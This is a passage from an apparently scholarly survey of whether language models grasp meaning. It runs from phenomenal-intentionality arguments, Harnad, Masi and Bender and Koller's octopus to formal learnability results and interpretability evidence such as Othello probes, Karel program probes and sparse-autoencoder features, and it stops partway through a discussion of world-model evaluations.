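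The argument that meaning requires experience starts from a problem like the one Putnam raised when he showed that the same true sentences fit many interpretations. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality say that even all the physical facts about you would not settle what you mean by "plus". You might mean addition, or you might mean "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If you have never added numbers that large, your past answers fit both. Yet you do mean addition, so something else must settle it, and defenders say that what it is like to think of addition does so. Woodward claims more generally that causal relations alone cannot make anything be about anything.

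This argument requires abstract thoughts to have distinctive feels, and introspection failed to settle whether they do. It also implies that physicalism about the mind is false, which many defenders of the argument would rather not accept. If the physical facts leave open what you mean, and your experience settles it, then the physical facts don't settle what you experience. It is also hard to see how a feeling could settle what you mean. Addition and quus differ over infinitely many sums that you have never considered, while the experience lasts a moment. The experience could favour one of them only if it were already about addition, and how a state comes to be about addition is the question we started with.

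### What it feels like to understand Chinese

Harnad, who argued that symbols need grounding, thinks that grounding and feeling are separate. In *Minds, Brains and Turing* (2012), he asks how Searle could know that he doesn't understand Chinese if he had been writing excellent Chinese letters for 40 years. Harnad answers that Searle would lack the feeling of understanding it, and that only Searle could know this for certain.

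Harnad then considers a robot that can recognise, handle and discuss things as well as any person for a lifetime. Its words would be grounded, but he thinks we could still ask whether it meant anything by them, because it feels like something to say a thing and mean it. He imagines a brain scan revealing that Searle, whom people knew as a professor, relative and friend, had always been such a robot. Harnad doubts that the scan would make us as confident that Searle had never meant anything he said as we were that he meant nothing by his Chinese. In the Chinese room, we could explain this by the fact that he had never learned the language.

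In a discussion of the paper at Consciousness Online (2011), a commenter named Robinson objected that feelings matter to whether a robot deserves moral concern, but not to whether it uses words meaningfully. Harnad replied that it is not true by definition that a robot that passes the robot test understands. He is right, but this doesn't show that the missing ingredient, if there is one, is feeling.

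The Chinese room gives less support to Harnad's answer than he thinks. If you asked Searle in English what a character meant, he couldn't tell you, and if he received a request in Chinese to open the window, he wouldn't get up. We can tell from this, without knowing anything about his feelings, that he doesn't understand Chinese. A better test would be someone who could translate every character and follow every request but reported that it all felt like nonsense. Harnad is right that something would be wrong if a person talked sense for 40 years while feeling that it was nonsense, but many people would say that she understood Chinese and had a strange disorder of self-awareness.

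### Masi's conscious-semantics thesis

Masi (2026) argues in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?* that Harnad was wrong to separate grounding from consciousness. The journal Qeios approved the paper after peer review in May 2026. Masi distinguishes two things that people call understanding. Operational competence is the ability to use words correctly, reason with them and act on them. Intrinsic understanding requires that the words mean something *to* a subject. Masi's conscious-semantics thesis is that "intrinsically grounded meaning plausibly requires phenomenal consciousness". In an earlier version, *No Qualia?*, he made the stronger claim that AI could become general intelligence "only if it possesses conscious experience".

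Masi concludes from two examples that physical patterns have no meaning until a mind gives them one. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication measures the information in a message without regard to what it means. And a single drawing can look like a vase or like two faces, so the marks alone don't determine what it depicts. Neither example shows that the mind has to be conscious, because a causal or functional theory can also say that a pattern's meaning depends on the system that uses it.

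He then turns to Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that human feedback can ground a language model. Masi objects that the human judges supply the connection to the world, which only moves the problem from the machine to the people. But if an artificial network can't ground its own vectors, we need to explain how a brain can ground its own states. Coelho Mollo and Millière's explanation is that evolution and learning selected brain states because they carry information about the world. Masi has to show that this explanation fails for brains.

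Masi thinks meaning requires conscious experience, and for the same reason he thinks a robot body would not be enough. Cameras and motors would add a dictionary of sensor readings to the model's dictionary of words, and a model of the world would organise them better, but Masi thinks all of this is still numbers. He imagines a machine that records exactly how its sensor readings change as it moves, predicts them at several levels of detail, and gets around successfully while experiencing nothing. In his view, the machine would still be in the Chinese room. He similarly objects that theories such as Millikan's may explain why a state counts as representing danger, but not why danger *feels* significant.

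Masi's imaginary machine shows, at most, that these theories don't explain experience, which Millikan's theory was never meant to explain. This is a failure to explain meaning only if meaning is a kind of experience. The point about numbers depends on the same premise, since the nerve impulses that travel from an eye are no more like a horse than pixel values are. Masi thinks the impulses lead to an experience of the horse, but the pixel values don't.

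He defends the premise by saying that grasping a meaning is itself a quale, a felt quality like the sweetness of sugar. No description can tell you what an apple tastes like if you have never eaten one. He says even physicists think of mass through the feeling of resistance and of temperature through the feeling of warmth. Words such as "justice" refer to nothing we can see or touch, and he thinks they get their meaning from the feel of thoughts and emotions.

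The apple example shows that you need experience to know what an experience is like, but not that you need it to understand the word "apple", which people with no sense of taste use perfectly well. Masi accepts that people blind from birth can understand talk about colour, and compares them with language models. Like Harnad, he thinks the difference is that blind people have other senses to build on. But he doesn't explain how feeling a ball helps anyone understand "red". A blind person who knows that ripe tomatoes are red, and that red is closer to orange than to blue, seems to have learned this from what people told her.

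Masi also cites Project Prakash, which treats blind children in India. In 2011 its researchers reported on children aged 8 to 17 who had been blind from birth and had just gained their sight. At first the children struggled to recognise by sight objects that they knew by touch, but they improved within days and had almost fully learned to do so within months. Masi takes this as evidence that meaning arises from connections between different kinds of experience. The result does suggest that the connection between sight and touch isn't innate. But the children were conscious throughout, so the study can't show what consciousness contributed. A robot whose camera and touch sensors had been trained separately would also need practice to match one with the other.

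Masi's other evidence is a list of mistakes by AI models. An irrelevant sentence could make them get a maths problem wrong, and a model asked how many American states begin with K might answer four: Kansas, Kentucky, Kansas and Kentucky. These examples come from models of about 2023 to 2025, which current models far surpass. Masi concedes that such failures don't prove that the models lack consciousness or intrinsic understanding. Yet he also suggests that a glaringly irrational mistake could be evidence that a machine has no experience, and could be the basis of a new test, though he can't yet say how the test would work. This suggestion fits badly with his own distinction, because if operational competence doesn't require experience, a machine could stop making such mistakes without becoming more conscious.

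### A difference that nobody could detect

In philosophy, a "zombie" is a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no conscious experience. If original meaning requires experience, nothing a zombie says has original meaning. Yet it would give you good directions, laugh at your jokes and explain what it meant when you misunderstood it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if we can't tell zombies from people who really understand, the distinction between them seems to make no difference.

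An undetectable difference can still be real. If zombies were possible, it would matter a great deal whether a patient having surgery without anaesthetic was a zombie, even if the surgeon had no way to find out. The objection is stronger against meaning than against pain, because our main reason for saying that people understand words is to explain what they do with them. Harnad holds that a causal explanation of what people do leaves no room for feeling as a separate cause. If so, the feeling of understanding "hamburger" doesn't enable anyone to order one.

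A defender of the thesis could reply that zombies are impossible, because anything organised like a person would be conscious, so experience would not be an undetectable extra. But a machine with the right organisation would then be conscious too, and the thesis would give no reason to deny that it understands.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a person's experience doesn't match their brain's processing. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7. Your brain processes the question correctly and you say "12", but you experience hearing and understanding "what is the sum of 10 and 14". If experience determines what you understood, you misunderstood the question and gave the wrong answer to the one you thought you heard, whereas if the processing determines it, you understood the question and had an odd experience.

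Suppose this had happened with every sum all your life. You would still count out five coins and then seven, and complain when a shopkeeper gave you the wrong change. It would be strange to conclude that you had never understood what "5" meant. The case counts against the claim that experience fixes *what* you mean, which the argument about "plus" and "quus" relied on. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that understanding requires some kind of conscious experience, since you are conscious throughout.

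### Understanding without the feeling, and the feeling without understanding

You believe that grass is green even in dreamless sleep. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can say that this belief is a disposition to have conscious thoughts about grass. Other cases are harder for them to explain this way. Some people with damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision say they can't see an object but often identify it correctly, a condition called blindsight. In masking experiments, people process the meaning of things they do not report seeing.

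Masi replies that these people may be conscious of what they process but unable to report or remember it. We can't rule this out, but he could give the same reply to any example of unconscious understanding. The reply also weakens his case against machines, because if people can have experiences that leave no trace in what they say or remember, the lack of such traces in a language model is little evidence that it has no experience.

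People can also feel that they understand something when they don't. You might be certain that "enervated" means full of energy, and feel no different from someone who knows that it means drained of energy. Harnad admits that he may be talking nonsense even when he feels that he knows what he means. In *Understanding Understanding* (2021), he says that to understand something is to have a correct causal explanation of it, and no feeling can make an explanation correct. A defender can answer that the feeling makes your words mean something to you, even if they mean something else to everyone else, but then you can't use the feeling to judge whether you have understood anyone.

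In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. He uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness, which is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once. Masley claims that where understanding does depend on consciousness, it depends on aspects of access consciousness that current AI models can replicate. He does not argue that any of these models has phenomenal consciousness.

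Masley thinks people resist this because they imagine the mind as a private cinema in which a little self watches everything. He calls this view folk-Cartesianism, and in it thinking, understanding and experience are inseparable. An earlier post, *AI and Folk Cartesianism*, lists three intuitions behind it: that a unified self observes our mental processes, that we know our own experience with complete certainty, and that all knowledge rests on first-person experience. Harnad relies on the second when he makes Searle the only sure judge of whether Searle understands Chinese. Even if Searle can't be wrong about how the characters feel to him, it doesn't follow that he must be right about whether he understands them.

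Masley also compares "understand" with "lift". Only people and animals used to lift things, but nobody objects when we say that a forklift does. The comparison doesn't settle which view of understanding is right, because Masi could answer that lifting was always about what happens to the load, whereas understanding is also about what happens in the one who understands. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) suggests that, under certain conditions, we can say that language models have knowledge, beliefs and desires, provided that we don't build anything as demanding as experience into those words. It recommends more caution about saying that they are conscious.

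## Can a system learn what words mean from text alone?

Even if meaning doesn't require consciousness, text might not contain enough information for a language model to learn what words mean. Bender and Koller (2020) made the best-known argument that it doesn't, in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They objected to claims that the language models of the time, such as BERT and GPT-2, "understood" what they read. The dispute began in 2018 with a blog post and a long argument on Twitter, which *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts.

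### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

Bender and Koller think O could manage small talk, which has to be coherent but doesn't depend on the details of either island. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks B how it went. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it can't build the catapult. But B used to answer messages with similar words by saying "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A may well accept it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make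 a weapon from them. O can't give a useful answer. When Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Unlike the man in Searle's room, who never gives a wrong answer, Bender and Koller's octopus eventually gives a reply that reveals it doesn't understand. They expect any system trained only on text to fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". In Haugeland's terms, this is a "poor substitute" claim, so the performance of real systems is evidence for or against it.

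Current models can easily suggest how to fend off a bear with sticks. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, because developers no longer train these models only on text, but it does count against one of Bender and Koller's reasons for it. They argued that people always have new things to say, so a system that hadn't learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system can also learn general patterns that apply to new messages, as the GPT-2 sentences with new grammatical structures showed.

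### From "only form" to "no meaning"

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding e means working out i. A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context. If someone tells you that a photographer asked them "to do a Napoleon", you have to go beyond the conventional meaning of the words and guess that they mean a pose with one hand inside the coat.

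Communicative intents are about things outside language, and conventional meanings need some link to the world that makes sentences true or false. The training data contains only expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a model can't learn how expressions relate to either intents or conventional meanings.

Bender and Koller give two more examples. In one, researchers train a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without showing it what any program does, and then ask it to run a program. In the other, a model learns from English text and, separately, from photographs without captions, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call these tests ridiculous because nothing in the training prepares the model for them, and they think the octopus is equally unprepared.

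The weak step in the argument is the move from what the data contains to what a system can learn from it. Tree rings contain no rain, but scientists can use them to tell which years were dry. Text is also a trace of what people meant, and Bender and Koller agree that O learns "a reflection" of A's and B's intents. But scientists learned to read tree rings by comparing some of them with rainfall records, and a text-only model has nothing outside its text to compare it with.

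The task in Bender and Koller's photograph example has turned out to be less hopeless than it seemed in 2020. Schnaus and colleagues' blind matching experiment showed that text can contain a lot of information about which words go with which pictures, even if nobody has paired them. The experiment doesn't fully answer Bender and Koller, because the researchers had to supply the picture categories and the rule for matching.

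Bender and Koller also point out that children don't learn language just by hearing it. Dutch-speaking children who watch German television don't pick up German, and infants learning English came to distinguish Mandarin sounds after hearing them from a person in the room, but not after hearing them on television. These findings are about children, and a system that reads trillions of words may learn differently. The television examples are also somewhat at odds with Bender and Koller's view that pairing text with photographs could help a machine learn meaning, since television pairs speech with pictures.

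### The library without pictures

In 2023, Bender presented a version of the octopus thought experiment with a person in place of the octopus. Someone who can't read Thai has unlimited time in the National Library of Thailand, but every book that contains pictures or another language has been removed. Bender asks how that person could ever find out what the remaining books mean.

If you notice twelve words that often appear in the same order in Thai text, you might guess that they are the months. You have then learned something about Thai, but only because you already knew about calendars. In effect, you are trying to match the structure of the text to the structure of your own knowledge of the world, whereas a text-only model has only the text.

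If you also had an English library, you might be able to translate the Thai without a dictionary. Bender and Koller discuss systems that learn translation from separate collections of text in two languages. They say that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary translation software, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. You would learn what the Thai books meant from such a translation, but only because you already understood English.

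The library therefore illustrates well why structure alone doesn't determine what words refer to. But it is a poorer guide to how much a system can learn from structure, because nobody can keep a whole national library in mind and look for patterns across all of it at once.

### Do readers supply the meaning?

Bender and Koller attribute A's mistake to the way listeners normally interpret language. People who write English nearly always mean something by it, so A assumes that B is writing, reads O's words with their usual English meanings and works out what B must have intended. On this account, O's messages make sense only because A interprets them.

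In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) develops this into a general account of conversations with language models. A model's output becomes part of a conversation when people interpret it, but only people decide whether it is correct and answer for the consequences. On this view, making a claim means taking on a commitment that others can challenge and hold you to. Fenoglio argues that a model doesn't take part in that practice, and that no improvement in its performance could show that it does. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a role in it.

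Readers do a lot of interpreting, even when the writer is human. But a reader's interpretation can't explain why advice works. If O had told A to lash a sharp stone to the longest stick, and the spear had stopped the bear, something in O's message would have matched how stones, sticks and bears behave. Defenders of the view can say that this information came from the people whose messages O had read, but people also get much of their knowledge from others.

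Fenoglio's account is mainly about whether a model's outputs count as claims. A model could lack the standing to make promises or assertions and still have internal states that represent bears.

### What a learner can work out from assertions

Programmers often include small tests in their code, such as a line that sets x to 3 followed by a line asserting that x equals 3. They usually expect these assertions to be true, so a model that reads enough code could learn something about what programs do. Bender and Koller accepted this, but said that developers would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret the tests. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how much assertions could teach an ideal learner.

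The learner can choose any two expressions and a context, and check whether the expressions have the same value there, but it never receives the value itself. It succeeds if it can represent each expression in a way that shows, for any given context, whether two expressions have the same value.

Merrill and colleagues proved that the learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid. For example, to represent "2+2", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, starting with the shortest, and checks whether each one equals "2+2". The first match is "4", so the learner represents "2+2" by the position of "4" in the list. The same procedure gives "1+3" the same position, so the learner can tell that the two sums are equal.

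The second theorem concerns languages in which an expression's value can depend on its context. Suppose a language has a secret number M, which is either a whole number or infinity. A program names a number n and defines a function that is true if n is less than M. Suppose the learner asks whether the function equals "True" when n is 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and the answer is yes each time. At some point the learner has to stop asking and settle on a representation. But the answers so far fit both an infinite M, which makes the function always true, and an M of 1,000,001, which makes it false for every n from 1,000,001 up. The same problem arises wherever the learner stops, so Merrill and colleagues conclude that no learner can succeed for every possible M.

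They describe this as a limit on systems that learn from text without grounding, and expect something similar to hold for natural language, though they don't prove it. The example seems to show a more general limit, which comes from having finitely many observations of a rule that covers infinitely many cases, as with "plus" and "quus". Someone who ran these programs and watched the results, but couldn't look up M, would get the same information as the learner and have the same problem. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find out all it needs with about twenty questions, by halving the range each time.

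Even under the positive theorem, the learner only learns how expressions relate to one another. Putnam's permutation argument implies that the learner does not learn what they refer to.

### If you have two cats, do you say that you have a cat?

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. "John has at least two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the other way round. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proved that, under certain assumptions about speakers, the probabilities of texts are enough to determine which sentences entail which.

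In their simplest case, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose four equally common kinds of speaker think that John has zero, one, two and three cats, and the only sentences available are "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has at least two cats". Anyone who says "at least two" also believes "a cat", and is equally likely to say either next. But someone who says "a cat" may think that John has only one, so on average these speakers are three times as likely to repeat "a cat" as to say "at least two" next. In general, with speakers of this kind, x entails y exactly when a speaker who has said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x. A model that had learned these probabilities perfectly would therefore contain information about which sentences entail which, even though it had learned only from text.

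Real people don't pick true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues' more realistic speakers try to be informative and brief, so they avoid saying what the listener already knows. For these speakers, the test is

score(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and $ marks the end of a text. The first two terms compare adding y after x with stopping after x. The last two make the same comparison for repeating y. Repeating yourself tells the listener nothing new, and neither does adding y if x already entails it, so the score is zero when x entails y. If y is news to the listener, the score is higher.

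This result applies to an ideal model. Merrill and colleagues estimated that applying the test by counting sentences would require a text of about 10¹⁰ sentences to test four-word sentences and 10¹⁷ to test ten-word sentences. The larger figure is about ten million times the training data of GPT-3. A neural network can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but they doubted that the models of the time did so well enough.

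Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using pairs of sentences that people had labelled. On the general datasets, the test distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance, and better models generally did better. However, entailed sentences got higher scores than other sentences, while the theory predicts lower ones. The predicted direction worked better only for some narrow cases, such as sentences that differ in "and" and "or".

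The most likely explanation is that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In samples from books, news, Wikipedia and other sources, between 0.24 and 1.88 percent of sentences followed from the five sentences before them, far more than speakers who avoid redundancy would produce. One restaurant reviewer complained about the taste and texture of some oysters and then concluded, "Fairly disappointed in the oysters." Because people write conclusions and summaries like this, a sentence is *more* likely to come next if it is entailed by the text before it. Merrill and colleagues show how a theory of explanation might account for the reversal, but they don't yet have one that also predicts the exceptions. They also acknowledge that errors in the models' probabilities could be responsible.

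These results count against the claim that no meaning can be learned from form. Models learn some entailments by predicting text, and entailment is central to conceptual role. If conceptual role is part of meaning, then the models have learned some meaning. The results don't show that the models know what any word refers to, since Putnam's exchange of Paris and Warsaw would leave every entailment the same. The reversal is also a reason to interpret such evidence cautiously, since the researchers needed sentences that people had already labelled to tell which way to read the scores.

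### Smelling a flower and reading about one

Kennington asks his students what "red" means. They suggest it is a colour or mention wavelengths of light, but children learn the word by seeing red things, without knowing any of that. If experience contributes something to meaning that text can't, we might expect language models to differ most from people in how they relate words to the senses and the body.

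Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this on about 4,442 words that thousands of people had rated on 18 scales in two earlier projects. Seven scales covered qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six asked how much people experience something through a particular sense, such as smell or touch, and five asked how much they experience it through actions of a body part, such as the hands or torso. Four models rated the same words with instructions matched to the ones given to people. For each scale, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

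| Model | Training data | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Learning from images seemed to help. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely connected with vision in people's ratings, and the strength of this connection accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in improvement across scales. In the comparison of Gemini with PaLM, the figure was 26 percent. But the models in each pair differed in other ways, and their developers had published few details of the training. Gemini had also learned from images but still didn't reach human levels on any sensory scale, even vision.

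Newer models rate words more like people do. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales covering the senses, movement, emotion, social life and quantity. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and the estimated human ceiling was 0.89. Larger models did better, and two small ones that the researchers examined closely were weak on the senses.

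The results were very different when the models had to come up with properties themselves. Chlapanis and colleagues gave models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each, using the instructions from an earlier study of people. They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, inner states and emotion, social life, and verbal associations. Models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned inner states less often. The correlation with people's answers was at most 0.37, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.97, and larger models did no better. A second experiment with different words gave similar results. The models' answers resembled one another much more than they resembled people's.

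Chlapanis and colleagues think that more text won't close this gap, because predicting words naturally favours verbal associations. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. Developers train chat models to give informative answers, so a model may respond to a request for properties of "justice" with something like a definition. People with different occupations might also list different properties without disagreeing about what the word means.

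A model that rates "flower" high for smell may have learned only that people rate it that way. According to *Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026), earlier researchers substantially improved a model's estimates of the age at which people learn words by training it on 2,000 human ratings. This training gave the model no experience of childhood. Someone born without a sense of smell might also rate "flower" differently from other people without misunderstanding the word. Rating experiments measure how much of people's reported experience a model can recover. Whether that is a measure of meaning depends on whether experience is part of what words mean, as theories of grounded cognition hold.

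### What remains of the argument

Researchers were divided on this question before chatbots became widely used. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues concluded that scepticism about whether future models could understand language "may be premature", though they didn't think it obvious that such models ever would. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense.

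Few leading models now learn from text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses "LLM" for systems that may also process images, computer code and commands to tools. Developers also train leading models on human feedback and practical tasks. Bender and Koller explicitly limited their argument to systems trained only to predict strings. They said it doesn't apply if the training data also includes photographs, signs of whether a conversation succeeded, or people's labels for how sentences relate. So by their own account, current models could have learned some meaning.

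For a text-only model, the answer depends on what counts as meaning. The model can learn a good deal about which sentences follow from which, and the names it uses may inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text. If meaning requires a speaker's own communicative intentions, language models are "constitutively unable" to grasp it, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) puts the sceptics' conclusion. That conclusion depends more on the definition of meaning than on a lack of information in the text.

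Current models still learn mostly from text, but Harnad's estimate for dictionaries suggests that even a little training on images and tasks could make a difference to what they learn from it. He thinks a learner needs about 1,000 words that are connected to the world. If training on images and tasks connects those words, text could supply most of the remaining vocabulary. Harnad himself would not accept photographs as a substitute for handling things, but that disagreement is about how the first thousand words get their meaning.

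## What do the internal workings of AI models show about meaning?

A language model might write good text by using statistics about which words occur together, or it might keep track of the things the text describes. Its output alone often can't show which it is doing. But researchers have looked inside models and found internal states that seem to stand for squares on a game board, intersections in Manhattan and the Golden Gate Bridge.

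### Reading a state and showing that the network uses it

Suppose you want to know whether a network's internal activity contains information about a certain square on a game board. You run the network on thousands of games. Each time, you record the activity of one layer, which is a list of numbers, and note whether the square was occupied. You then train a probe, a small classifier, to tell from the list alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

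score = w · x + b

where x is the list of numbers, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, and b is a constant. A positive score means "occupied". If the probe is usually right about new games, the activity contains information about the square.

Recovering information from a network with a probe doesn't show that the network uses that information. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained probes on a network whose weights were still random. The probes got about 74 percent of the squares on an Othello board right, compared with 53 percent for always guessing "empty". The network had learned nothing, but its activity was a scrambled record of the moves so far, and the probes learned to recover part of the board from it. A trained network can also contain information that it doesn't use, just as the noise of a car's engine indicates roughly how fast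 the car is going but doesn't affect its speed.

To test whether a network uses the information a probe detects, researchers change the network's internal activity so that the probe gives a different reading, let the network continue, and check whether its output changes to match the new reading. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the idea with a story about a crow. Two friends play Othello by a window and call out their moves. A crow outside, which can't see the board, starts calling out moves too, and nearly all of them are legal. The friends find two kinds of seed on its perch, laid out in a grid that matches the discs on the board. They rearrange some of the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. It is then hard to deny that the crow was using the seeds to keep track of the game.

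### A board that the network never saw

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so you can't tell who owns a square from who played there.

Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the next move in 20 million games of Othello, each written as a list of moves such as C5 and D6. A program had generated the games by picking legal moves at random. The model was not given the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that open with C5, a quarter of the game tree, still made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time.

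Probes with one hidden layer misread only 1.7 percent of the board's squares from the trained network's activity. Li and colleagues then changed that activity so that the probe read one square differently, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that were legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 if the change had no effect. The result also held for 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. No game in the training data could have led to those boards, so this is strong evidence that the network works out legal moves from an internal state that represents the board.

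Linear probes had misclassified at least 20 percent of squares, which was a concern because a more complex probe might compute part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier probes had been trained to detect the wrong property, the colour of each disc. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so the legality of a move depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on which are black. When they trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", the error rate fell below 10 percent. The network also seemed to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough when few squares are left.

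Beckmann and Queloz add that the directions the probes find for neighbouring squares lie close together and form a rough map of the board. This is weaker evidence because Li and colleagues had found a more jumbled version of the same grid in an untrained network, and nobody had shown that the trained network uses the layout.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the synthetic games, every model had an error rate below 0.1 percent when predicting the next move, and 3 to 6 percent when producing two moves in a row. Learning ordinary language first often made a model worse at Othello. They also mapped one model's internal states onto another's without paired examples, and report up to 99 percent accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding. They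 present this as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's claims about what models can learn from form alone. The result suggests that different networks learn similar representations of the board. But as with the translator that Jha and colleagues built for text models, matching one model to another doesn't connect either to anything outside the models.

### Separating what the model contains from what the probe works out

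A probe trained on labelled examples might learn to compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the model. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*.

One study trained a model on short programs in Karel, a teaching language with commands such as "move", "turnLeft" and "putMarker" that control a robot on a grid. Each of the 500,000 training texts described five grids before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself. The texts never showed the grids while the program was running. After training, the model received new sets of grids and wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of them.

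While the model was writing each program, Jin and Rinard used probes to look for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each command. A probe with one hidden layer scored 79.1 percent on a combined measure of the three. This is consistent with the model tracking the robot, but the model might only store the starting grids and the list of commands, leaving the probe to work out where the robot must be.

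For the control, they changed what the commands meant without changing the programs. In one version, "turnLeft" and "turnRight" swapped meanings. In the other, every command got a new meaning, so that "turnRight" moved the robot forward, for example, and "move" turned it left. They worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to find those positions in the model's original activity. If the activity held only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones, since either set of meanings would be equally easy to apply to the list. The new probes did worse, scoring 76.7 percent with left and right swapped and 66.7 percent with everything changed. The first drop is small, but swapping left and right only mirrors the robot's path, so the new positions are easy to work out from the original ones.

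The control is good evidence that the model's activity matches the real meanings of the commands better than the changed ones. It is weaker evidence that the model uses this information, because the intervention changed the meanings but not the model's activity. The probes' scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together over the second half of training, which is the best sign that the model uses the information.

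Jin and Rinard's training texts included the results of running each program, so their experiment doesn't test Bender and Koller's Java example. But the model received those results only as more text to predict, and its internal activity came to contain steps in running the programs that the text left out.

### One state for many descriptions

Researchers know in advance what a network might need to track in Othello and Karel, but in a large language model they have to search for it. The search is hard because a model represents more things than a layer has units. This is possible because each thing corresponds to a direction in the layer's space and the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. To separate these directions, they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the layer's activity from a much larger set of units. A penalty keeps most of those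 units close to zero at any one time. Each unit then tends to respond to a single recognisable thing, or "feature".

In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied this method to their model Claude 3 Sonnet and identified millions of features. Beckmann and Queloz report that one of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including its name, descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", mentions in different languages and pictures. Other bridges and San Francisco landmarks activated it only weakly, if at all. In 2025, other researchers described a feature that responded to the word "eye" in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes on a screen.

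Fodor's theory of mistakes seemed to imply that a text-only model's state for horses is about the word "horse" rather than the animal. That argument is much less convincing for a model's state for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to many different words and to pictures, because the bridge is the obvious thing these inputs have in common.

When the researchers fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature can affect what the model writes. But an intervention this large is weaker evidence of how a model normally works than Li and colleagues' changes to single squares, which led to specific new moves that could be predicted. Researchers still disagree about how often sparse autoencoders find features that the model uses, and some of the features may be statistical artefacts.

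### Good routes from a bad map?

A network can do well on the usual tests while tracking very little. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and ends only when the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

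Three networks were trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NW, E". One network learned from shortest routes, one from nearly shortest routes and one from random wandering. Between 96 and 99 percent of the routes they produced were valid, and the first network found the shortest route 97 percent of the time.

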